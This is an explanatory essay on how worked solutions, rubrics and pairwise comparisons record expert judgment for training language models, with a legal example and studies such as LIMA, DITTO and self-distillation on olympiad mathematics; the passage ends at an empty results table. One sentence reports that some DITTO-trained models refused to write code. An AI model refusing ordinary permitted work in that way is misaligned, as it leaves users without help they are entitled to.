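# What worked solutions, grading rubrics and pairwise comparisons capture of expert judgment

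## Expert judgment and the ways a model can learn from it

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots, pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals to help train them. The companies want the models to learn expert judgment, which is an experienced practitioner's ability to produce good work, and to tell good work from bad, in cases that no rule settles. Training requires a record of that judgment, and most records take one of three forms. A worked solution, also called a demonstration, is a complete answer that the expert writes for the model to imitate. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or program uses to score answers to one or more related tasks. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same task is better. Experts also write critiques, which comment on the faults and merits of one answer,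 and rationales, which give the reason for a score or choice. Both fall somewhere between a rubric and a bare comparison.

Worked solutions, grading rubrics and pairwise comparisons each leave out part of an expert's judgment. How much they have to leave out depends on how much of what experts know they can put into words.

### What experts know but do not say

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows how to do or recognise but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explained it by the difference between attending to a thing and relying on it. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on dozens of small muscular movements, and a doctor attends to the disease and relies on signs in the patient's appearance. Polanyi held that nobody can attend to a thing and rely on it at the same moment, so a batsman who looks at the bat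 misses the ball. People can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or unaware of the signs they rely on. That is why medical students who know the symptoms from a textbook still have to learn diagnosis at the bedside, under a teacher.

His clearest example is the human face. The British police kept a file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness picked the closest matches to form a composite picture. The file was in effect a checklist for a face, but the picture still served only as one clue among others.

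Experts may also be wrong about what they rely on. Polanyi cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Reacting to nonsense syllables is very different from practicing medicine or law, and Polanyi granted that such studies covered only a narrow part of the subject. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that an expert's list of criteria accurately describes how the expert decides.

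Polanyi thought the tacit part of a skill could be at least partly recovered. Studying a skilled person's movements can reveal some of it, though never all. A pupil can also learn what the teacher is unable to put into words, by trying to follow the instructions and finding the knack along the way.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for incidental reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group and depends on the group's sense of what fits the occasion. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee".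 The three usually occur together and feel alike to a learner.

The standard example of the relational kind is a laser. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) retell how many early builders of one type of gas laser worked from circuit diagrams and put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short, and their lasers could work. They did not need to understand why lead length mattered, which someone later worked out and wrote down.

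Collins illustrates the collective kind with the master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins and Thorne describe a case in which Collins sent a competently written paper by a physics professor to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists, who recognised it as fringe work and declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal, the author had achieved little, and the paper and journal kept citing the same small circle. Collins and Thorne remark that one could build an index of self-citation, but that it would be hard to know where to put the cut-off. A written criterion can therefore include the right cue without a threshold for applying it.

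They argue that physicists pick up such judgments mostly through talk inside closed groups, which language models do not have access to. They also accept that people could put parts of that talk into a model "by hand". Paying experts for training data does this on a large scale.

### Unstated, or impossible to state?

Economists have tended to think philosophers make too much of tacit knowledge. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. As Kimble describes it in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, their scheme separates knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge they could articulate but have not, and knowledge they cannot articulate, which Cowan, David and Foray put aside as not very interesting. On their account, much of what looks tacit is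 a rulebook that a group has absorbed so thoroughly that nobody consults it any more. Whether to write the rest down depends on the costs and benefits.

Kimble objects that this assumes tacit and explicit knowledge can be cleanly separated. In Polanyi's view they cannot, because every explicit statement needs a reader who already understands a good deal. The costs also recur, because a community's language keeps changing and the rulebook must be updated to match.

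Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that tacit knowledge cannot be written down even in principle. Cheng's example is a butcher in an old Chinese parable. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, and so on in a circle. Cheng says that discrete rules cannot capture variables that continuously define one another, and that Collins is therefore wrong to call bodily tacit knowledge explicable. As evidence, Cheng cites the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and encoding their answers as if-then rules. Their failure shows that the rules people managed to write were not enough, which leaves open whether other rules could be. A rubric also differs from an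 expert system because whoever applies it brings an understanding of language and of the field to each criterion.

Collins's account of collective knowledge is also disputed. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins has shown only facts about how individuals interact. The dispute matters little for training data, because people learn the standard from other practitioners either way.

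The dispute over whether expert judgment can be stated matters most for rubrics, because a rubric contains only what someone managed to write down. For a worked solution or a comparison, the expert just has to do the work or recognise good work. Like Polanyi's pupil, the model may then learn something the expert could not have put into words, but it may also learn something unintended, such as a bias toward long answers.

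### Eight aspects of a judgment, in one case

In an invented example, a founder owns all the shares in Orrin, a company that runs computer systems for a manufacturer called Brackley. Their services agreement has a change-of-control clause, which lets Brackley terminate on thirty days' notice if control of Orrin changes. The agreement defines control as the power to direct Orrin's management, through shares, by contract or otherwise. The founder plans to sell 40 per cent of the shares to an investment fund and asks a lawyer whether the sale would trigger the clause. The investment agreement, which the founder attached without comment, also lets the fund appoint three of Orrin's five directors, which could give it control even though a 40 per cent stake looks safe.

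The lawyer's judgment here has at least eight aspects, and we can assess a training format by checking which of them it records.

| Aspect | In the share-sale case |
|---|---|
| The right result | The sale probably gives Brackley a right to terminate |
| The steps to it | Read the definition of control; find out who can direct management after the sale; compare with before |
| The cues noticed | The right to appoint directors, in a document the founder did not mention |
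| The weight given to competing considerations | Three board seats out of five count for more, under this definition, than the founder's remaining 60 per cent |
| The standard for good enough | "Probably" and half a page will do, because a letter to Brackley can remove the risk |
| Overall quality, recognised but not stated | Of two correct drafts, a senior lawyer knows at a glance which one to send |
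| The reasons | The parties chose a wide definition so that Brackley could leave if someone else came to run Orrin |
| The spread of opinion among experts | Many lawyers would ask Brackley for a waiver; some would keep quiet, since asking invites Brackley to reopen the price |

Steps and reasons are easy to confuse. The steps are what the lawyer does, in order, and the reasons are why those steps are right for this clause. A lawyer who has read a hundred such clauses may take every step correctly but say little about the reasons.

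Yuan (2026) argues in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* that the usual training data, demonstrations and preferences, shows what an expert does or chooses but not how the expert interpreted the situation. Experts under similar constraints reach different judgments, and the same choice can come from different reasoning. Yuan proposes a theoretical model and does not test it, but the last row of the table supports the point, since the lawyer who asks for a waiver and the lawyer who keeps quiet may agree completely about which clause the founder has signed.

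### The same judgment in three formats

Here is the lawyer's answer as a worked solution:

> Yes, the sale would probably let Brackley end the agreement on thirty days' notice. The clause applies if control of Orrin changes, and it defines control as the power to direct Orrin's management, not a majority of the shares. You will keep 60 per cent, but the fund will appoint three of the five directors, and a board majority can direct the company. I suggest getting a written waiver from Brackley before you complete the sale.

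As a rubric, with ten points in all:

1. Concludes that the sale probably gives Brackley a right to terminate (4 points).
2. Identifies the fund's right to appoint three of the five directors (3 points).
3. Applies the agreement's own definition of control, not a 50 per cent test (2 points).
4. Advises the founder to obtain a written waiver before completing the sale (1 point).

For a comparison, the lawyer reads two drafts and picks one.

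> **Draft A.** Probably yes, because the fund will appoint three of the five directors and the clause defines control as power over management. I recommend getting Brackley's written waiver before you complete.

> **Draft B.** Change-of-control clauses vary widely, and this one defines control as power over management. You keep 60 per cent of the shares, but the fund will appoint three of the five directors, so Brackley can probably terminate. You should obtain a written waiver before completion.

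The lawyer picks A. Both drafts satisfy all four criteria, so the rubric gives them ten points each. Only the comparison records the preference for A, and it does so as a single letter. Another lawyer might have picked B because it mentions the 60 per cent.

### From expert data to a trained model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use a worked solution. The training program gives the model the founder's question, then goes through the lawyer's answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the lawyer's word more likely. After training on many such examples, the model tends to produce similar answers.

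Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers instead. The model drafts several replies to the founder, something scores them, and the program makes the better-scoring replies more likely and the worse-scoring ones less so. Then it repeats the cycle, on this task and on others. Researchers call the model in training the policy, since they treat it as a rule for producing answers. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on automatic rubric writing, gives the usual statement of the aim:

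$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a task from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi$ produces with parameters $\theta$, and $s$ is the score. The goal is to find the parameters for which the model's answers score highest on average. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a version that subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model the policy started as.

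No expert could score every answer by hand, so a developer can use a reward model, a second model fitted to human judgments that gives any answer a number. For each pair like A and B, the program raises the number for the answer the expert chose relative to the number for the other. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability of being chosen. Comparisons suit this work partly because they are quick. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, says that judging is far easier than generating, and that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. That is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and it may hold less well where checking a legal or medical answer takes as long as writing one.

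The other stand-in is a grader, a language model that applies a rubric to an answer or chooses between two answers. In *RubricArmor*, the grader marks each criterion pass or fail, and the reward is the fraction passed. With the weights above, a reply to the founder that omitted the waiver would earn nine points out of ten.

Developers use worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. They use comparisons to train a reward model and give rubrics to a grader, then use the scores from either for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. A worked solution can also become a reference answer, which a grader treats as correct or somebody uses to write a rubric. A grader with a rubric can sort a model's answers into better and worse, which produces comparisons that no expert made. When either kind of score is used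 in training, it has to be reliable on many answers that no expert reads.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic sequence, which OpenAI put together to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and used reinforcement learning to push the model toward higher-reward answers. OpenAI also released its instructions to the contractors, which Lambert describes as pages of guidance on ranking for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so even then the rankings were based on a written standard.

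Since then, developers have increasingly put the written standard into the reward itself. Shan and Shao trace the change through Mu and colleagues, who used written rules directly as rewards in 2024, to Gunjal and colleagues, who score each answer against a checklist for its task. They say this is attractive because people can read why an answer scored badly and can change what the training rewards, and neither is easy with a reward model's single number.

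## What a worked solution shows and what it leaves out

A worked solution gives the model a whole answer to imitate, whereas a reference answer need only contain the result to be checked. For the founder's question, "Brackley can probably terminate" would do as a reference answer. A model could reach that conclusion by claiming that any sale of shares triggers a change-of-control clause, which is bad law, and a grader that checked only the conclusion would pass it. In a worked solution, the lawyer also commits to the reasoning that leads to the conclusion.

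### The imitation loss

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions works by reducing a quantity called the imitation loss. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives it for expert physics solutions, and the formula is the same for legal advice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y^*$ is the expert's answer, split into $T$ tokens, which are words or parts of words. The term inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives to the expert's next token, given the question and the expert's answer so far. A model that gave every token in the expert's answer a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

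Suppose the lawyer has written "the fund will appoint" and the next word is "three". If the model gave "three" a probability of 0.9, the word adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the probability was 0.05, it adds about 3. The same rule applies to every token, whether it is the number the advice depends on or the word "the".

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the training target as a probability of one for the token in the expert's example and zero for every other token. A lawyer who wrote "waiver" might have been just as happy with "consent", but the target probability for "consent" at that position is zero, the same as for an unrelated word.

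With enough data, it matters less that each worked solution shows only one of several acceptable choices. Some lawyers write "waiver" and some write "consent", and a model trained on all of them learns roughly how often each occurs. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) makes this point about a model learning from a teacher model, where fine-tuning on tokens sampled from the teacher is an unbiased stand-in for matching its full set of probabilities. But a few hundred expert answers to a few hundred different questions rarely include the same situation twice, so the model has to fill in the alternatives from what it learned earlier.

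### What the model can copy

The lawyer's four sentences still show a lot about how to answer. The lawyer answers the question before explaining the answer, and goes from the clause to the shares, then the directors and then the advice. The lawyer uses the word "probably" once, without adding a page of caveats. The answer also stops when the founder knows what to do, and since training examples normally include a marker for the end of the answer, the model practices stopping there too.

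The text leaves out the options the lawyer considered and dropped, and the reasons for dropping them. For example, the lawyer may have thought of asking the fund to accept two board seats and decided that it would refuse. The examples also include no bad answers, such as the tempting mistake of saying that the founder keeps control by keeping 60 per cent. Training makes that mistake less likely only as a side effect of making the lawyer's words more likely.

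A worked solution also doesn't show how much each part matters. Leaving out "thirty days' notice" would make the advice a little less useful, but leaving out "three of the five directors" would remove its basis. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes changing the loss, objects to imitating every part equally because an expert's text is only one possible path to the solution.

The solution path a writer chooses can affect how well a model trained on the solution performs. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the same models on different sets of answers to the same questions. On a test of using software tools, one model scored 45.7 per cent after training on one set and 33.9 per cent after training on another. On grade-school mathematics, scores from the best and worst sets differed by less than two points.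 Other language models wrote these answers with the correct result in front of them, so the study doesn't show how much the choice matters when experts write the answers.

### Two lawyers, one answer

Two lawyers, Lind and Okafor, each send the founder the same advice:

> Yes, probably. The fund will appoint three of the five directors. Get Brackley's written waiver before you complete.

Lind read the definition of control in the agreement and saw that power over management was enough. Okafor never looked at the definition, because he assumes a board majority means control in every contract. Their answers match token for token, so training on either one gives the same loss, the same parameter updates and the same model.

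The founder then asks about a contract with another customer, which defines control as owning more than half the shares. Lind says the sale is safe, since the fund will own 40 per cent. Okafor says it is not. The model's answer will depend on what it had already learned about contracts, because the original example fits both ways of thinking. A developer who wants the model to reason like Lind has to add cases like this one, where the two lead to different answers. Having the lawyers write their reasons into the solution also helps, although people sometimes misreport what they relied on, as Polanyi's example of the nonsense syllables showed.

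The nearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) fine-tuned a small model on human solutions to 417 competition problems, each of which it had failed in 32 attempts. The model became very good at those problems but worse at new ones. This was partly because the human solutions skipped steps, so the result is not a clean test of the case of Lind and Okafor. It does show that a model can learn to reproduce solutions without acquiring the reasoning that would carry over to a changed problem.

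### When the model leaves the expert's path

During training, the model predicts each token from the expert's preceding text, but in use it continues its own text. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this mismatch makes errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps.

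The square arises because one mistake can lead to others. After its first mistake, the learner may be in a situation that no example covers because the expert never got into it, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, and up to $T$ steps can follow it. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps, mistakes that didn't lead to others would average 0.1 per task, while the bound allows 10.

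In the founder's case, the model might write "You will keep 60 per cent, so control stays with you." No lawyer wrote that sentence, so no example shows how a lawyer would continue from it, and the most likely continuation is more reassurance. The model also gets no practice at recovering from its mistakes during training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that whenever the model predicts a wrong token, the program replaces it with the expert's token before the model predicts the next one, so every example implies that all the earlier steps were right.

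Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches, adds those answers to the data and trains again. In legal work, a lawyer would read the model's half-written reply and write the next sentence. The method worked well when they taught a program to steer a car in a racing game, but it needs an expert available during training, and their guarantee is much stronger when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. A lawyer can easily continue after a clumsy phrase, but if the reply has misread the contract, the best next sentence is one that retracts the mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, being able to ask the expert gives no advantage.

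Later theoretical results are more favourable to plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the logarithmic loss given above and finds that the number of examples a learner needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The result assumes that the model can behave exactly like the expert and that the total score for a task has a fixed range, which suits advice that a client judges as a whole. In a simplified experiment on generating text, the imitator's performance barely depended on length. How badly errors compound therefore depends heavily on how close the model can get to the expert.

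### Learning from a few examples

A model that already knows a field may need very few worked solutions. The best-known demonstration is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone. Crowd workers rated the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and in 65 per cent of cases against an OpenAI model that had also learned from human preferences. Adding more examples without more variety helped little, but adding 30 example conversations greatly improved LIMA's ability to hold a conversation.

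Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text, and that examples mainly teach it which format to use. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Their evidence comes from everyday requests, for which crowd workers compared their model's answers with those of models that have since been replaced and said which they preferred. This evidence is weaker for law or medicine, where a layperson may prefer a well-presented answer that is wrong.

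The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes examples that show a model decisions it would not reliably reach alone from examples that reinforce a style among answers it could already give. The lawyer's answer mostly teaches tone if the model already identifies the board seats. Otherwise, it may teach the model to look for them, though one example is unlikely to be enough.

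DITTO, a method introduced in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), supplies some of the bad answers that a worked solution leaves out. It briefly fine-tunes a model on fewer than ten demonstrations by one person, then has the model write its own answers to the same prompts. It treats each demonstration as better than all of the model's answers, and later answers as better than earlier ones, and trains the model on these comparisons.

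In one test, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails, then compared emails generated by different methods without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO won 68.8 per cent of its comparisons and ordinary fine-tuning 55.5 per cent. GPT-4 won 51.6 per cent with the person's example emails in its prompt and 46.9 per cent with instructions the person had written. The gap between the two GPT-4 results is small, but it fits the idea that people can show what they want more easily than they can state it. One of the researchers also made 500 pairwise comparisons, and a model trained on these still did worse than DITTO with four demonstrations. That result comes from only one person's emails. Some DITTO models also lost general skills and, for example, refused to write code.

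Mendes, Park and Ritter tackled harder material. Their method gives the model an expert's solution and has it write a fuller version in its own style. Training then moves the model toward how it behaves when shown the whole solution, and away from how it behaves when shown only the key results. With fewer than 1,000 solutions, this raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts by up to 31 per cent. That measure is forgiving, since a lawyer's client, for example, gets only one answer. The work suggests that expert solutions can teach difficult reasoning, but that models may first need them in a form closer to their own.

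### Can a model exceed the expert it copies?

There is a simple argument that imitation cannot produce a model better than the experts it learns from:

1. Fine-tuning pushes the model to give each possible answer the same probability that the experts give it.
2. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it succeeds. It then answers as if somebody had picked one of the experts at random for each question.
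3. The average quality of the model's answers is therefore the average of the experts' quality.
4. An average cannot be higher than the best value in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$ and $\hat f$ is the trained model, then with $k$ experts who are equally likely to answer any question:

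$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The proof assumes that the model draws its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned, but developers can change this with a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable choice. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always takes that choice, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. If each expert makes different mistakes, the vote removes many of them. The model can even outdo a single expert who makes random mistakes, because the right answer is still that expert's most common one.

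Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training models on the games of players below a given rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players, which the researchers connect with a lack of diversity in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with invented facts. They trained a model on 100 artificial experts who each knew as little as 20 per cent of the facts, and it answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

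The artificial experts made independent mistakes, but real lawyers study the same textbooks and can make the same ones. If most of them would have ignored the investment agreement because the founder did not mention it, a majority vote repeats the oversight. Abreu and colleagues accept that real people share misconceptions, but show that a model can still do better than any one source if people write mostly about what they know. A developer can arrange that by sending each question to a specialist. A long answer is still not quite a vote on the advice as a whole, because the model picks the most probable token at each step.

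Another objection is that a model could work out what the expert was aiming for and then pursue that aim better than the expert did. Shaikh and colleagues make this case for DITTO, which in effect infers a score from the demonstrations and trains the model to raise it. They prove that the model will outscore the demonstrations if these leave enough room for improvement and the trained model ends up close enough to the best achievable one. Their experiments measured whether the writing resembled a person's own or pleased that person, not whether it surpassed the person's work. DITTO also assumes that every demonstration is better than every answer the model writes, so when the model's draft is better, DITTO trains it to write something worse.

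## Steps that experts skip without noticing

Experts leave steps out of the solutions they write, often without realising it. This is an example of the expert blind spot, the failure to notice steps or difficulties that have become automatic. Much of the evidence for it comes from school algebra, where researchers compared what teachers expected students to find hard with what students got wrong.

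Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 mathematics teachers to rank twelve problems by how hard their students would find them. In one problem, a waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and ends up with $81.90, and the student has to find the wage. Other problems posed the same calculation in words without a story, or as the equation x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. Two groups of high-school students had already attempted problems of these types, with the following success rates.

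| Form of the problem | 76 students | 171 students |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 59% | 60% |
| Words without a story | 54% | 48% |
| Equation | 37% | 29% |

On average, the teachers expected the equation to be the easiest of the three. Only 8 of the 67 consistently ranked equations as harder than problems in words, as did 8 of the 35 education researchers who answered a similar survey. Both groups correctly expected a problem to be harder when the unknown number comes at the start.

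The students' written work helps explain the mistake. Many of them subtracted the tips from the total and divided by six, which needs no algebra. Students succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with informal methods like this one, and about half the time when they manipulated symbols. A teacher who has read equations for twenty years probably no longer notices that reading one is a step.

In a second study, *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) had 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers rank problems in the same way. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, report how well the rankings matched students' results, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The middle-school teachers' rankings scored 0.73, while those of the high-school teachers, who had studied more mathematics,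 scored 0.

Knowing more mathematics may not be the cause, since the two groups of teachers also used different textbooks. The rankings in the first study closely matched the order in which the teachers' textbooks introduced the material. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, partly avoided this problem by studying 48 people still training to teach. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before word problems. Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, found the same pattern among 40 trainees, but one trainee Lo interviewed knew a lot of mathematics and still put word problems first. Expertise seems to make the blind spot more likely but not inevitable.

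*The curse of expertise* (Hinds, 1999) found a similar bias in estimates of time. In one study, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long a complex task would take a beginner. In a second, Hinds varied people's expertise experimentally. People with more expertise predicted less accurately in both studies, and techniques meant to stop them from underestimating did little to help. People with an intermediate level of skill may have been the most accurate. *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers* (Hellmann and Nückles, 2013) found that the design of a task also affects how far teachers overestimate novices.

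These studies measured predictions about learners and did not count the steps experts left out of their writing, so the connection between the two is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because someone who thinks a step is obvious has little reason to write it down.

Writers on professional training often say that experts describing a task unaided leave out about 70 per cent of it. They usually credit Richard Clark, David Feldon and colleagues, who work on cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled work. To calculate such a percentage, researchers compare the expert's account with a full list of steps, which they generally make by interviewing several experts and merging the results. The figure therefore depends on how finely they divide the task, and the list may omit steps that every expert has stopped noticing. There is no agreed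 list of steps for writing a lawyer's letter, so there is no good reason to apply the 70 per cent figure to legal advice.

### Left out on purpose, or no longer noticed

The lawyer who advised the founder relied on the fund's board majority without writing that boards usually decide by majority vote. The founder already knows that, and the lawyer could add it immediately if asked.

Suppose that, out of habit, the lawyer also went straight to the section on directors when opening the investment agreement. That step is missing from the answer too, but the lawyer may not remember taking it. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali argue that some of an expert's steps have become automatic and leave less of a trace in memory, so the expert has less to report. Novices work deliberately, one step at a time, and can report the steps afterwards.

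Asking the lawyer to show every step would probably restore the sentence about majority votes. It would do little to reveal the habit of checking the directors, because the lawyer doesn't know that anything is missing. If pressed for an explanation, the lawyer may construct a plausible one, much as the people in the nonsense-syllable experiment named the wrong syllables. Changing the case may work better. A developer could give the lawyer the founder's question without the investment agreement and see whether the lawyer asks who will appoint the board.

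### Why a gap that a reader can fill harms a model

A human reader can stop and work out a step that a solution skips. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model no chance to do this, because it only trains the model to predict the expert's next token. If the expert goes straight from the clause to the conclusion, the model minimizes the imitation loss by doing the same.

Skipped steps matter because a language model does much of its working in the text it writes. Each new token can draw on the steps already written, so fewer steps leave the model less to build on. Before fine-tuning, the model might have listed the directors and counted who appoints them before answering the founder. After training on short answers, it may just give the result. It would probably still be right about a simple clause, but its answer about a complicated one may be little better than a guess.

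In December 2024, Simonds and Lau (2024) tested this in *REL* on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students. One set of training data consisted of the standard solutions, which go directly to the answer. For the other, Simonds dictated his thoughts to speech-to-text software as he solved problems, including false starts. In one recording he misreads a question about a frog jumping between lily pads, corrects himself and wonders whether there is a simpler method.

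Speaking aloud caught some things that written solutions leave out, such as trial and error, but Simonds and Lau report that implicit steps were still hard to put into words. They used language models to expand the recordings with more explanation and checking, then edited the results by hand. They also removed algebra slips, because a model trained on solutions containing them began making mistakes in calculations it had previously got right.

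They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on each set and tested it three times on the 30 problems of the 2024 contest. It got 6 of the 90 attempts right before training, 5 after training on 1,000 standard solutions, and 17 after training on 100 of the expanded solutions. Training on standard solutions made its answers shorter, while training on the expanded solutions raised their average length from 826 tokens to 2,152.

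Those scores are now of historical interest, and the test was small. The expanded solutions were longer and included more checking and more of the missing steps, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. It does show that adding more terse solutions could not make up for what they lacked.

### How a model can expand an expert's solution

Mendes and colleagues wanted human solutions for a different reason. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. An expert's solution would be most useful for those problems.

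They built two sets of solutions. For the first, they took 903 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 and kept the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, had failed. The solutions, often several for each problem, came from a wiki that mathematics enthusiasts maintain. The second set covered 669 olympiad proof problems, with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. A proof has no final answer for a program to check, so ordinary reinforcement learning could not use these problems.

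Mendes and colleagues blame the failure of direct imitation, described in the last section, on the style of the human solutions as well as the missing steps. Many current models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, in which they try an approach, notice a problem and go back. A finished human solution shows none of this, so fine-tuning on it trains a model to drop habits that had been helping it.

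Their remedy begins with a frozen copy of the model, which they call the teacher. They give it the problem and the expert's solution, and instruct it to solve the problem as though for the first time, without mentioning the solution or taking any intermediate result as given. In one geometry problem, the expert says without proof that an angle is acute, and the teacher's expanded version includes the reasoning. The expanded versions were about four times as long as the originals.

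This worked less well with models that write long passages of reasoning, because the teacher kept referring to the solution it had been told not to mention. The teacher also corrected itself less often, since it already had the answer. So Mendes and colleagues let the model write one token at a time without seeing the solution, and had the teacher check each token. The teacher kept each token to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8 and replaced the others with its own. They stopped these texts after 256 tokens, well under a page, so the reasoning models trained only on the opening of each solution.

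Expansion has its own problem, which Mendes and colleagues call a rationalisation shortcut. The teacher is given the result and sometimes forces the working to reach it. In one example, it derived an expression with an irrational part and ignored that part to get the right answer. In the founder's case, a teacher given "Brackley can probably terminate" might reach that correct conclusion for a legally wrong reason, that 40 per cent is a large stake and therefore gives the fund control.

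To discourage such steps, they use a second frozen copy of the model, called the negative reference. It sees only the intermediate results from the expert's solution, which a simple program extracts, and the final answer if there is one. With nothing to connect the results, this copy tends to jump from one to the next. Training then minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\Big(D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{T}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{NR}}\big)\Big)\right]$$

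$M_\theta$, $M_{\text{T}}$ and $M_{\text{NR}}$ are the probabilities that the model in training, the teacher and the negative reference assign to each possible token at position $t$ of the expanded solution. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The first term pulls the model toward the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference with a strength set by $\gamma$. Mendes and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.1$ after trying values from 0.01 to 1.

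The push is gentle at that setting. At a single position, the loss is smallest when each token's probability is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{M_{\text{T}}}{M_{\text{NR}}^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

If the teacher gives two words equal probability and the negative reference gives the first word ten times the probability of the second, the model's target makes the first word about three-quarters as likely as the second.

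Mendes and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a problem in one attempt, and how often at least once in 128 attempts, before and after training on the 417 problems.

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
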